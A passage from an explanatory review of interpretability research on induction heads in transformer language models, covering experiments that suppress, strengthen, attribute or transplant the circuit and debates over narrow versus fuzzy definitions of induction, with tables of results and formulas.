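The fall under HAPAX can't be used to calculate how much of an ordinary model's token-loss difference comes from induction. Suppose that 10% of 50th tokens and 35% of 500th tokens complete a repeated pair, and that every model has a loss of 3.0 nats on all other tokens. These invented figures show what happens with different losses on the repeated tokens:

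| Model | Loss on repeated tokens | Average at the 50th token | Average at the 500th token | Token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 1.0 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| Doesn't copy | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Avoids repetition | 5.0 | 3.2 | 3.7 | −0.5 |

The gap between the model that copies and the one that avoids repetition is 1.0 nats, twice what copying contributes. HAPAX may have this problem. After 5,000 steps, its loss on new text was 3.76, compared with 2.67 for the ordinary model and 2.70 for the model that had skipped random tokens.

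### Adding practice in copying

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) both suppressed and strengthened induction by reweighting the training loss in a two-layer attention-only model with 3 million parameters. They estimated how each training token affected each of the model's 16 heads, identified the tokens most closely tied to the induction circuit, and multiplied the loss on those tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4. Many of these tokens were parts of rare biological terms on their second appearance. With a weight of 0, almost no induction heads formed. With weights of 2 and 4, the heads formed sooner and had higher prefix-matching scores, and models trained with a weight of 4 often had three induction heads instead of the usual one or two. Previous-token heads followed a similar pattern.

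The experiment shows how much one can control the circuit through the data, at least in a very small model. Wang and Murfet did not test few-shot learning.

*Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* did, in models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. Its method adds short snippets to ordinary training text. Each snippet consists of 20 random tokens, a space and the same 20 tokens again, so only copying can predict the second half. Two other versions reverse the second half or choose its direction at random. The probability of inserting a snippet before a natural passage falls steadily during training:

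$$m(t) = 0.5\left(1 - \frac{t}{T}\right)$$

Here $t$ is the number of natural tokens so far and $T$ is the total budget. The probability starts at 50% and averages 25%.

The comparison matches compute by giving all models of a given size the same number of weight updates on sequences of the same length. Snippets therefore replace natural text, and the extra practice in copying is a net benefit only if it helps more than the text it replaces. Forward-copying snippets raised perplexity on natural text (the exponential of the average loss, where lower is better) from 21.8 to 25.8 in the smallest models and from 14.1 to 14.9 in the largest.

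The paper reports that induction appeared "earlier" with the snippets, meaning in earlier layers of the finished model rather than earlier in training. The strongest induction heads were about three layers closer to the input at 0.13 billion parameters, and about two layers closer at 0.5 billion, than in models trained only on natural text. At 1 billion parameters, the natural-text models had the earlier and higher peaks in induction. They also had 12 heads with positive induction scores, compared with 6 in the models trained with forward-copying snippets. At least on these measures, the paper's claim that snippets reliably increase induction activity doesn't hold for its largest models. Models trained on reversed snippets developed almost no heads for copying backwards, so training on a pattern doesn't guarantee that a model will form a circuit for it.

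Few-shot performance did not consistently improve. On 14 standard benchmarks, the natural-text models were within 0.3 percentage points of the closest or best snippet version at every size. On 19 simpler tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list, results were similar at the two smaller sizes, but at 1 billion parameters the natural-text models were clearly better.

I would not count this as strong evidence against induction heads.

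Training on natural text already produces induction heads, so extra training on the snippets could add little even if few-shot learning depended on these heads completely. The snippets also teach only exact copying, which is of limited use in many of the tasks. At 1 billion parameters, the models trained on natural text had stronger induction heads and better scores, which if anything supports a link between the two.

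The researchers also disabled the top 2% of induction heads in each layer and measured the percentage change in average accuracy on the 19 simpler tasks:

| Parameters | Natural text, induction heads | Natural text, random heads | Forward snippets, induction heads | Forward snippets, random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6 | +17.0 | −4.9 | +7.3 |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6 | −4.2 | −10.3 | +3.8 |
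| 1 billion | −19.5 | −4.0 | −14.5 | −2.6 |

Removing induction heads hurt the natural-text models more than the snippet models. The paper's explanation is that natural text leads a model to rely on a few important heads, while the snippets produce redundant ones. That is plausible, but if so, the smaller drops don't show that the snippet models used induction less, because the remaining heads may have taken over, as with circuits X and Y. The scores are also noisy. Removing random heads improved the smallest model's score by 17%.

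### Finding the examples that build induction heads

Instead of inventing data, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, looked for natural training examples that strengthen induction heads. They gave each example $z$ a score:

$$I(z) = -\nabla \mathcal{L}(z)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla f$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(z)$ is the model's loss on the example $z$, and $f$ measures how strongly a chosen head promotes the correct token in repeated random sequences. The gradients $\nabla$ describe how each quantity changes with the head's weights, and $H$ adjusts for the curvature of the loss. An example has a high score if learning from it should make the head better at copying.

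They used this method on Pythia models with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters, during the part of training when induction heads form. Many of the highest-scoring examples were XML, LaTeX, computer code or meaningless repeated strings. When the researchers retrained the models and ignored the highest-scoring examples, at most about 10% of the total, the heads formed later or were weaker. Repeating those examples made the heads form faster. Ignoring or repeating random examples had little effect.

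The heads eventually reached similar scores in all these conditions, so the examples mainly changed how quickly induction developed. Induction scores still rose when the researchers ignored 95% of the examples in part of this period. Induction seems useful for so much ordinary text that no small set of documents is essential for learning it.

In-context learning improved when Chen and colleagues strengthened induction and worsened when they suppressed it. They measured in-context learning by comparing the loss at the 500th token with the average loss over the first 50 tokens. This measure is close to the token-loss difference but also counts some of the gains made within the first 50 tokens. They call the result direct causal evidence for a link between the heads and in-context learning.

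The experiment shows that these documents affect both induction heads and the loss-based score, but not that the heads cause the whole change in the score. Highly repetitive documents could also teach a model other ways to use its context, and Chen and colleagues accept that there may be hidden confounders. They compared the selected examples with others matched for source, repeated pairs and triples of tokens, and other properties. The matched examples strengthened induction less, which suggests that the method finds more than simple repetition. But this comparison looked at the heads' scores, not in-context learning.

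These findings are consistent with HAPAX. In both studies, weakening induction also reduced how much context lowered the loss. Models trained with HAPAX could still perform abstractive tasks, which Chen and colleagues did not test.

The effect on individual heads differed between the 14-million and 160-million-parameter models. In the smaller model, which has 24 heads, the heads' scores mostly moved in the same direction, by at most about 0.1. In the larger model, which has 144, some heads became much weaker while others became stronger, which looks like compensation. One head's score fell by 0.26. If compensation is common in larger models, someone who tracks only the targeted head could see a large fall while the model's overall ability to do induction hardly changes. The evidence is preliminary, and two small models can't establish a trend with size.

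The kind of data that helps seems to carry over between model sizes. The researchers had a language model extract templates from the 2,000 highest-scoring examples for the 14-million-parameter model and write programs to generate similar text. Adding this text raised induction scores by about 10 to 16% in all four models. In the 160-million-parameter model, it worked better than text based on that model's own highest-scoring examples, which raised the score by only 2.6%.

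### Transplanting an induction circuit

Changing the training text always risks changing other abilities. *What Survives the Reset* avoids this by giving an untrained model the circuit itself.

The researchers trained a donor model with 127 million parameters on 100 million words of English. They then replaced its tokenizer, token vectors and output layer, which removed everything tied to the old vocabulary, and trained it on different English text. After 30 million words its perplexity was 70.9, compared with 88.4 for a model that started from random weights.

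To find out what produced this head start, they copied parts of the donor into random models and trained those on the same amount of text:

| Parts copied from the donor | Share of the donor's advantage |
|---|---|
| First layer | 14% |
| First layer and six random heads | 37% |
| First layer and two previous-token heads | 64% |
| First layer, two previous-token heads and four induction heads | 79% |
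| The same six circuit heads without the first layer | 15% |

In the opposite test, the researchers replaced the donor's first layer and six circuit heads with random weights, and only 6% of its advantage remained. Replacing the first layer caused much of this loss, since replacing it alone left 30% of the advantage.

The circuit needs the first layer because a previous-token head must find a position regardless of its token. The first layer's MLP adds nearly the same vector at every position, and the previous-token heads build their queries and keys from this constant. When the researchers set the MLP's output to zero (zero ablation), one head's previous-token score fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but when they replaced the output with its average (mean ablation), which preserves the constant, the score was 1.00.

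With a constant query and key, the attention score depends only on the distance $\Delta$ between two tokens. These models encode position by rotating pairs of coordinates in the queries and keys, which gives

$$\ell(\Delta) = \sum_p A_p \cos(\theta_p \Delta - \varphi_p)$$

where $\theta_p$ is how far pair $p$ rotates per token, $A_p$ is its strength and $\varphi_p$ is an adjustable offset. If $\varphi_p = \theta_p$, the pair contributes most at a distance of one token. For a pair that rotates by one radian per token, with a strength of 1, the contribution is 1.00 at distance 1, 0.54 at distance 2 and −0.42 at distance 3. Pairs that rotate slowly contribute an almost constant negative amount, which can cancel the score at distance 2 and leave only the preceding token with a positive score.

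Knowing this, the researchers could build the whole circuit by hand. They used statistics measured on the donor but copied none of its weights. Before any training, the hand-built induction heads had prefix-matching scores between 0.74 and 0.81. After 30 million words, the model's perplexity was 70.5, slightly better than the donor's, so it had recovered

$$\frac{88.4 - 70.5}{88.4 - 70.9} \approx 102\%$$

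of the donor's advantage. The head start therefore didn't depend on knowledge of English hidden in the donor's weights. A working induction circuit was enough.

In a longer run, most of the advantage disappeared as the ordinary model, which started from random weights, formed its own induction heads between about 15 and 30 million words. After 300 million words, the donor's perplexity was 32.9 and the ordinary model's was 33.2, a difference of about 1% that is within the variation between runs. A donor trained on artificial sequences of brackets had no induction circuit, yet its perplexity at this point was slightly lower, at 32.2.

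By the time the early gain faded, both models had induction heads, so comparing them could no longer show what the heads contributed. The fading therefore doesn't mean that induction had become unimportant. Better predictions of repeated text are a likely source of the early gain, but the researchers measured only perplexity and did not test in-context learning separately.

### What each change can establish

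The studies overlap surprisingly little in what they measured. A dash means that the researchers did not report the measure.

| Study | Induction heads | Largest model | Loss-based in-context learning | Few-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Şahin and colleagues | Weaker | 2.8 billion | Fell | Copying tasks fell, abstractive tasks largely held up |
| Wang and Murfet | Weaker or stronger | 3 million | – | – |
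| *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* | Stronger in the smaller models | 1 billion | – | No consistent gain |
| Chen and colleagues | Weaker or stronger | 160 million | Changed with induction | – |
| *What Survives the Reset* | Present from the start | 127 million | – | – |

Weakening induction is most informative when an ability survives. The HAPAX model's success at naming capitals is hard to explain if that ability requires many strong induction heads. Failures are harder to interpret. The HAPAX model was 19.1% accurate at choosing the first of three words, compared with 94.9% for the ordinary model. It may have lacked the circuit or learned not to repeat words from the prompt.

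If a model still learns an ability when it can't rely on induction during training, ordinary models may nevertheless use induction for that ability. The model has billions of tokens in which to develop a substitute that an ordinary model may never need. Wang and Murfet give a clear example of training data changing a model's method. They trained small transformers to recognise correctly nested brackets, using data that also fitted the simpler rule of checking for equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Some models learned the nesting rule and others the counting rule. After the researchers added nearly nested sequences to the training data, all 100 new models learned the counting rule. HAPAX might similarly lead a model to learn abstractive tasks in an unusual way.

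Strengthening induction can show that more of it helps, but if it doesn't help, the reason may be that ordinary training already provides enough. Strengthening induction would be more informative in models that have too little of it, either early in training or after HAPAX.

The transplant gives the clearest causal evidence, because the hand-built circuit adds an ability without changing the text. It goes further than the smeared-key experiment, which made induction heads easier to form but still relied on training to build them. The transplant shows what the circuit contributes to a model that would otherwise lack it, but not how much a fully trained model depends on it.

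Running the tests used for HAPAX on models with the transplant would address the precursor conjecture more directly. If induction heads help function vector heads develop, a model that starts with a hand-built induction circuit should form function vector heads earlier and improve sooner on abstractive tasks. If neither happens, the order in which the two kinds of head usually appear probably reflects how hard each is to learn.

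## Abstract copying and the definition of an induction head

The models that Şahin's team trained without a reward for copying could still name capitals and form plurals. Whether this is evidence against induction heads depends on how the term is defined. If an induction head only repeats whatever followed an identical token, another mechanism must have produced those answers. But if it can also match tokens that are merely similar, some of the apparent alternatives may be broader forms of induction.

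### Three heads in a 13-billion-parameter model

Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads narrowly, by how they copy repeated random tokens, then argued that the same heads do more on other kinds of text. Their examples are three heads from a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters:

| Head | Layer | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 21 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
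| Translation | 7 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Pattern matching | 8 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

The copying score measures how strongly a head's output favours the token it attends to over other tokens. (The paper's text puts the pattern-matching head in layer 26, although its list of scores has layer 8.)

The translation head worked on text with the same content in English, French and German. As the model read one version, the head attended to the word in an earlier version whose translation would come next, and its attention jumped around where the languages ordered their words differently. The head did not always raise the probability of the right word directly, which is consistent with its low copying score. The researchers guess that later layers process its output further. Under the paper's two-part definition, the head has the attention pattern of an induction head but copies weakly.

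To study the pattern-matching head, the researchers wrote lines that each followed one of four templates and ended with a colon and a number labelling the template. One template paired a month with an animal, and another a colour with an animal. After "January bird", the head attended mainly to the line with "April fish", not to "grey bird", which shares a word but has the wrong pattern. On similar problems, about 65% of the head's attention from the colons went to correct positions. If the four templates were equally common, spreading attention evenly over the earlier labels would give about 25%.

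These examples show that a single head can both copy random tokens and match categories, but not how common such heads are or how much they contribute.

### The fuzzy rule

Olsson and colleagues propose that these heads follow a looser version of the copying rule:

$$A^* B^* \dots A \rightarrow B, \qquad A^* \approx A,\; B^* \approx B$$

Suppose an English sentence contains "the dog" and its French translation has reached "le". Then $A^*$ is "the", $B^*$ is "dog", $A$ is "le", and the rule gives "chien".

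The rule loosens two steps. The head has to match "le" with "the", and some part of the model has to turn "dog" into "chien". The matching needs little new mechanism, because a head compares vectors and can treat "le" and "the" as the same if earlier layers have given them similar vectors. It is less clear that the head does the conversion, since later layers could do it.

The paper suggests two reasons why one head would copy both literally and loosely. Literal copying may be a special case of a general algorithm, just as repeating an English sentence is a special case of translating from English. Or the head may copy literally when it reads the tokens directly and more abstractly when it reads what earlier layers have computed. Olsson and colleagues could not reverse-engineer heads in models this large, so they tested neither idea.

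### One behaviour, several circuits

Even exact copying doesn't require a previous-token head. In "green lamp fell and green", the position-based circuit from GPT-2 copies the first "green"'s position number, 1, to the final "green". The induction head adds one to this number when it forms its query, so it attends to position 2, where "lamp" is. According to *Induction heads*, an illustrated guide to both circuits, the position-based circuit seems to form less easily because the model has to move positions between tokens and calculate with them.

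Both circuits produce the same attention pattern on random tokens, so a prefix-matching score can't be used to tell them apart. Elhage's team described a mechanism, but Olsson's team defined the heads by behaviour. Variengien argues in *some common confusion about induction heads* that people often overlook this difference, so many wrongly believe that researchers know how induction heads work in large models. *behavioral and mechanistic definitions often confuse ai* adds that the two definitions don't overlap perfectly even in very small models.

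Redwood Research tested the mechanism in a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. As *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* describes, the researchers ran the model on one text but took every input that the simple two-head circuit doesn't use from an unrelated text. If the simple circuit were a complete account, this would do no harm. They measured the loss after tokens where induction is especially useful:

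| What the induction heads could use | Lost performance recovered |
|---|---|
| The simple two-head circuit | 35% |
| Also the average attention of other first-layer heads | 62% |
| Also the last three tokens, in queries and keys | 76% |
| Also the full output of four first-layer heads | 91% |

The percentages are shares of the increase in loss, from 0.160 to 0.213, caused by feeding the heads an unrelated text throughout. Much of the missing performance came from matching more than one token and from heads that attend to other copies of the current token. These additions refine the idea of induction more than they contradict it, but they show that the simple circuit does not fully describe even the kind of model in which Elhage's team found it.

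Tests on random tokens can hide differences in what heads do on ordinary text. In GPT-2 small, Variengien points to four heads that score in the top 10% for both copying and prefix matching. On sentences like the one about Mary and John, two of them help detect the repeated name, and the other two copy the remaining name. He also reports heads in the same model that depend heavily on distant context but have low induction scores. Nobody knew whether those heads were doing a kind of induction that random tokens don't trigger.

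### Exact and partial matches

A head can also match only part of the preceding text. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* gives an exact formula for a two-layer circuit that compares the last $k$ tokens with the $k$ tokens before each earlier position. In its simplest form, the probability of token $m$ is

$$P(m) = \frac{\sum_{s:\,x_s=m} e^{\beta n_s}}{\sum_s e^{\beta n_s}}$$

where $x_s$ is the token at position $s$, $n_s$ is the number of the $k$ tokens that match, and $\beta$ sets how much each match counts.

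In the sequence A B C D B E A B, with $k = 2$, the last two tokens are "A B". C also follows "A B", so it has two matches. E follows "D B", where only the B matches, so it has one. The other four positions with two tokens before them hold D, B, A and B, and have no matches. With $\beta = 2$, the weights are $e^4 = 54.6$ for C, $e^2 = 7.4$ for E and 1 for each of those four positions, for a total of 66.0.

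| $\beta$ | C | E | B | A | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.4% | 19.3% | 14.2% | 7.1% | 7.1% |
| 2 | 82.7% | 11.2% | 3.0% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.7% | <0.1% | <0.1% | <0.1% |

When $\beta$ is large, the circuit copies only after exact matches. A smaller $\beta$ lets it also copy after partial matches, which helps when the exact context is rare.

The researchers trained small two-layer transformers, including standard ones with MLPs, on artificial sequences with a vocabulary of five tokens. The models learned this circuit, and the data influenced how strictly it matched contexts. When contexts that shared their latest token tended to have similar continuations, the models attended to both full and partial matches and gave the latest token more weight than the older one. When different contexts were unrelated and the text began with a special start token, the models attended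 only to exact matches and the start token.

This makes "exact match" a less precise criterion than it seems. An induction head that matches a single token would treat C and E the same, because both followed B. Only a head that looks further back treats E as a partial match. Heads in larger models differ in this respect. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) distinguishes induction heads that specialise in long matches from those that specialise in short ones. Saanum (2025), in *Not induction heads created equal*, found heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B that favour the latest successor of a repeated token, others that favour the first, and some that also use the tokens before it.

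### Copying tokens and copying words

Translation is awkward for a head that copies one token at a time, because a word and its translation often have different numbers of tokens. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) searched four models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters each for heads that copy whole words instead.

Suppose a model splits "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing". The researchers gave the model a list of random tokens followed by "waxwing", then the same random tokens again and a final "w". The model should continue with "ax". A second prompt had different tokens in its first half, so the model had nothing to copy. The researchers took one head's output at the token just before the final "w" in the first prompt, inserted it at the same place in the second, and measured how much the probability of "ax" rose.

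Ordinary induction would promote "w", the next token, at that position. A head that promotes "ax", the token after next, probably carries information about the whole word. The head's concept copying score is the average rise over 1,024 names and phrases. For the token copying score, the researchers replaced the word with random tokens and measured the probability of the next token.

The two scores were uncorrelated or negatively correlated across heads. When the next word was "windowpane", split into "window", "p" and "ane", the token heads attended to "window" and the concept heads to "ane". Models often store information about a whole word at its last token, so a word-copying head would be expected to attend there. The researchers also tested whether heads promoted the second of several random tokens. The largest effects in this test were at least three times smaller, so the concept heads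 don't seem to copy arbitrary lists.

Single heads had very small effects. The strongest concept head in Llama-2-7b raised the probability by an average of only 0.0011, about ten times as much as the runner-up. The better evidence comes from removing groups of heads by mean ablation. The researchers gave the model ten numbered words and a second list with the first nine answers, and the model had to supply the tenth. In Llama-2-7b, the results were:

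| Task | Token heads removed | Concept heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Copying random tokens | Fails | Little change |
| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Little change | Accuracy falls |

Copying English words still worked after either ablation, presumably because either group of heads can do it, as with circuits X and Y. With 32 token heads removed, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to copy, changing "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines" and leaving out a phrase.

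The separation was weaker for single-token words, where copying a token and copying a word are nearly the same. It also varied between models. In OLMo-2-7b, removing concept heads also harmed the copying of random tokens. In Pythia-6.9b, removing token heads also harmed translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues say they have no good explanation, but note that Pythia was trained on far fewer tokens than the other models, so its two kinds of copying may not have fully separated.

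Further tests on translation prompts distinguished the roles of concept heads and function vector heads. The researchers copied the outputs of 80 concept heads from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt about the word "child" into a Japanese-to-Chinese prompt about another word. The model tended to answer with the Chinese word for "child". Copying the outputs of function vector heads instead changed the language of the answer but kept its meaning. Concept heads therefore seem to supply the meaning, while function vector heads seem to supply the task. Translation needs both, so copying may still be important even if removing function vector heads causes a large drop in performance.

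The two groups overlap, since in each Llama model one head had the highest scores of both kinds. Some abstractive tasks also require more than copying a concept. A concept head could carry the idea of Kenya to the end of a prompt, but another part of the model would still have to produce "Nairobi".

### Induction between features

To find out why a head attends where it does, researchers at Anthropic divide the residual stream into features, directions that each stand for something recognisable, such as "the name of an aunt or uncle". Because the attention score is a product of query and key, it splits into a sum over pairs of features:

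$$s_{ij} = \sum_{a,b} f_a(i)\, g_b(j)\, \left(u_a^\top W v_b\right) + \text{remaining terms}$$

Here $f_a(i)$ and $g_b(j)$ are the strengths of features $a$ and $b$ at the two positions, $u_a$ and $v_b$ are their directions, and $W$ combines the head's query and key matrices. The largest terms show which features attract the head's attention.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic production model. The prompt mentions visiting Aunt Sally and ends with a second "Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The relevant heads attended both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles, although the completion looks like literal induction. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the keys of a chosen set of heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and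 predicted generic aunt names. This required altering roughly 3 to 10% of the model's heads. Fewer than half as many were enough when the researchers kept the attention of all other heads fixed, which suggests that other heads normally compensate.

A second prompt, about Aunt Mary Sue, ends with "Aunt Mary". The heads matched the current "Mary" with the information "the token after Mary" at "Sue", which is the standard induction match. They also independently matched the aunt-or-uncle feature at both positions. Exact and abstract matching therefore added to the same attention score, so it would be a mistake here to ask which of the two kinds of head was responsible.

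Other heads in the model match by resemblance alone. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, found one that attends from "gleam" at the end of a line of poetry to the line break after "dream". It matches the vowel sound, then promotes an exact copy of the token it attends to, the line break. They also found heads that match words across languages, antonyms, "aunt" with "uncle", and the first items of two lists. Early layers tended to contain heads that copy literally, and middle layers looser ones. A score based on identical tokens misses the looser heads.

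The numbered lists that Feucht and colleagues used may involve the opposite combination, an exact match with an abstract output. The label "10." appears in both lists, so a head could find the right word by matching the label exactly, but the model must then give that word in another language. Induction can therefore be abstract in either the matching or the output, and a single scale from "literal" to "fuzzy" would not show which.

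Some mechanisms in Claude 3.5 Haiku are much harder to call induction. When the model gives the French opposite of "petit", some heads carry the concept "small" and turn it into "large". Other heads detect whether two things fit together, such as "banana" and "yellow", and their output helps the model choose between "yes" and "no". In both cases the heads use earlier text, but they don't continue a pattern by repeating what came next.

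A clear boundary between induction heads and broader copying mechanisms may be hard to find. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues learned 100,000 features of attention in an 18-layer model. Features that performed induction relied mainly on known induction heads, which supports treating these heads as a real category. But when the researchers grouped features by the heads they used, the groups ranged smoothly from small to large, with no separate population of broad copying mechanisms. Limiting each feature to one head also made the description clearly worse, so some behaviours probably spread across several heads. The researchers describe these results as preliminary.

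### What each definition does to the hypothesis

The main cases compare as follows, with the fuzzy rule as the broad definition:

| Mechanism | Why it attends there | What it passes on | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token head | The same token came before | The next token | Yes | Yes |
| Concept head | A similar context came before | The meaning of a word | Usually no | Yes |
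| Rhyme head | A similar sound came before | A line break | No | Yes |
| Function vector head | The position holds an example's answer | The task | Usually no | Doubtful |
| "Opposite" head | The word needs an opposite | The opposite concept | No | No |

Under the narrow definition of an induction head, other mechanisms clearly contribute to in-context learning too. Llama-2-7b could still translate without its top-ranked token heads, although it could no longer copy random tokens. Narrow induction may still account for most of the token-loss difference, because ordinary text repeats itself a lot, but it can't fully explain how models learn tasks from examples.

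The broad definition is closer to what Olsson and colleagues proposed, since their hypothesis included the fuzzy rule from the start. Under this definition, several rival mechanisms are related to induction heads. The smeared-key experiment is also less relevant, because a one-layer model with smeared keys can match similar tokens only if their starting vectors are similar. It has no earlier layer to compute that "Sally" is an aunt's name or that "ane" completes a word. Applying the small-model result to broad induction requires assuming that the looser heads in large models develop from the same circuit or do the same job. The timing evidence has a similar limit, because prefix-matching scores identify only the heads that copy random tokens.

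A definition can also become too broad to test. Luger and colleagues studied a head that helps to answer multiple-choice questions. It attends to content that the model has marked as relevant and copies it, which they describe as much like induction. But if any head that finds and copies relevant content counts as an induction head, the hypothesis comes close to saying that attention does most in-context learning, which is hard to dispute because only attention moves information between positions. A more useful definition would require the head to choose a position because what came before that position resembles the current context. This would include the rhyme head but exclude a head that chooses an answer because it is correct.

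### Conflicts that a definition can't settle

Researchers disagree about whether the same heads copy both tokens and meanings. Olsson and colleagues relied on this overlap to connect their random-token test with translation, but Feucht and colleagues found little overlap between the leading heads of each kind. Part of the disagreement may come from how heads were scored. The translation head in the 13-billion-parameter model had a high prefix-matching score but a low copying score, so a test based on a head's effect on the next token might not have classed it as a token head. The two groups also studied different models. Feucht and colleagues did find a few heads that copy both tokens and meanings.

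The results for Pythia-6.9b are harder to reconcile, because both concern narrow induction heads in the same model. Using ablation with exclusion, Yin and Steinhardt found that few-shot accuracy hardly depended on induction heads in larger models, including this one. Feucht and colleagues found that removing token heads from it damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms. They did not exclude function vector heads from removal, so some of the damage could come from heads that are both token heads and function vector heads. The tasks also differ, since keeping track of a place in a numbered list may require exact matching even when the answer is abstract.

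The evidence from training is also mixed. Some of the leading concept heads in OLMo-2-7b had high token copying scores earlier in training, as one would expect if literal copying develops into abstract copying. Feucht and colleagues saw no clear pattern of this kind in Pythia-6.9b, although Yin and Steinhardt found that many function vector heads in Pythia models began as induction heads.
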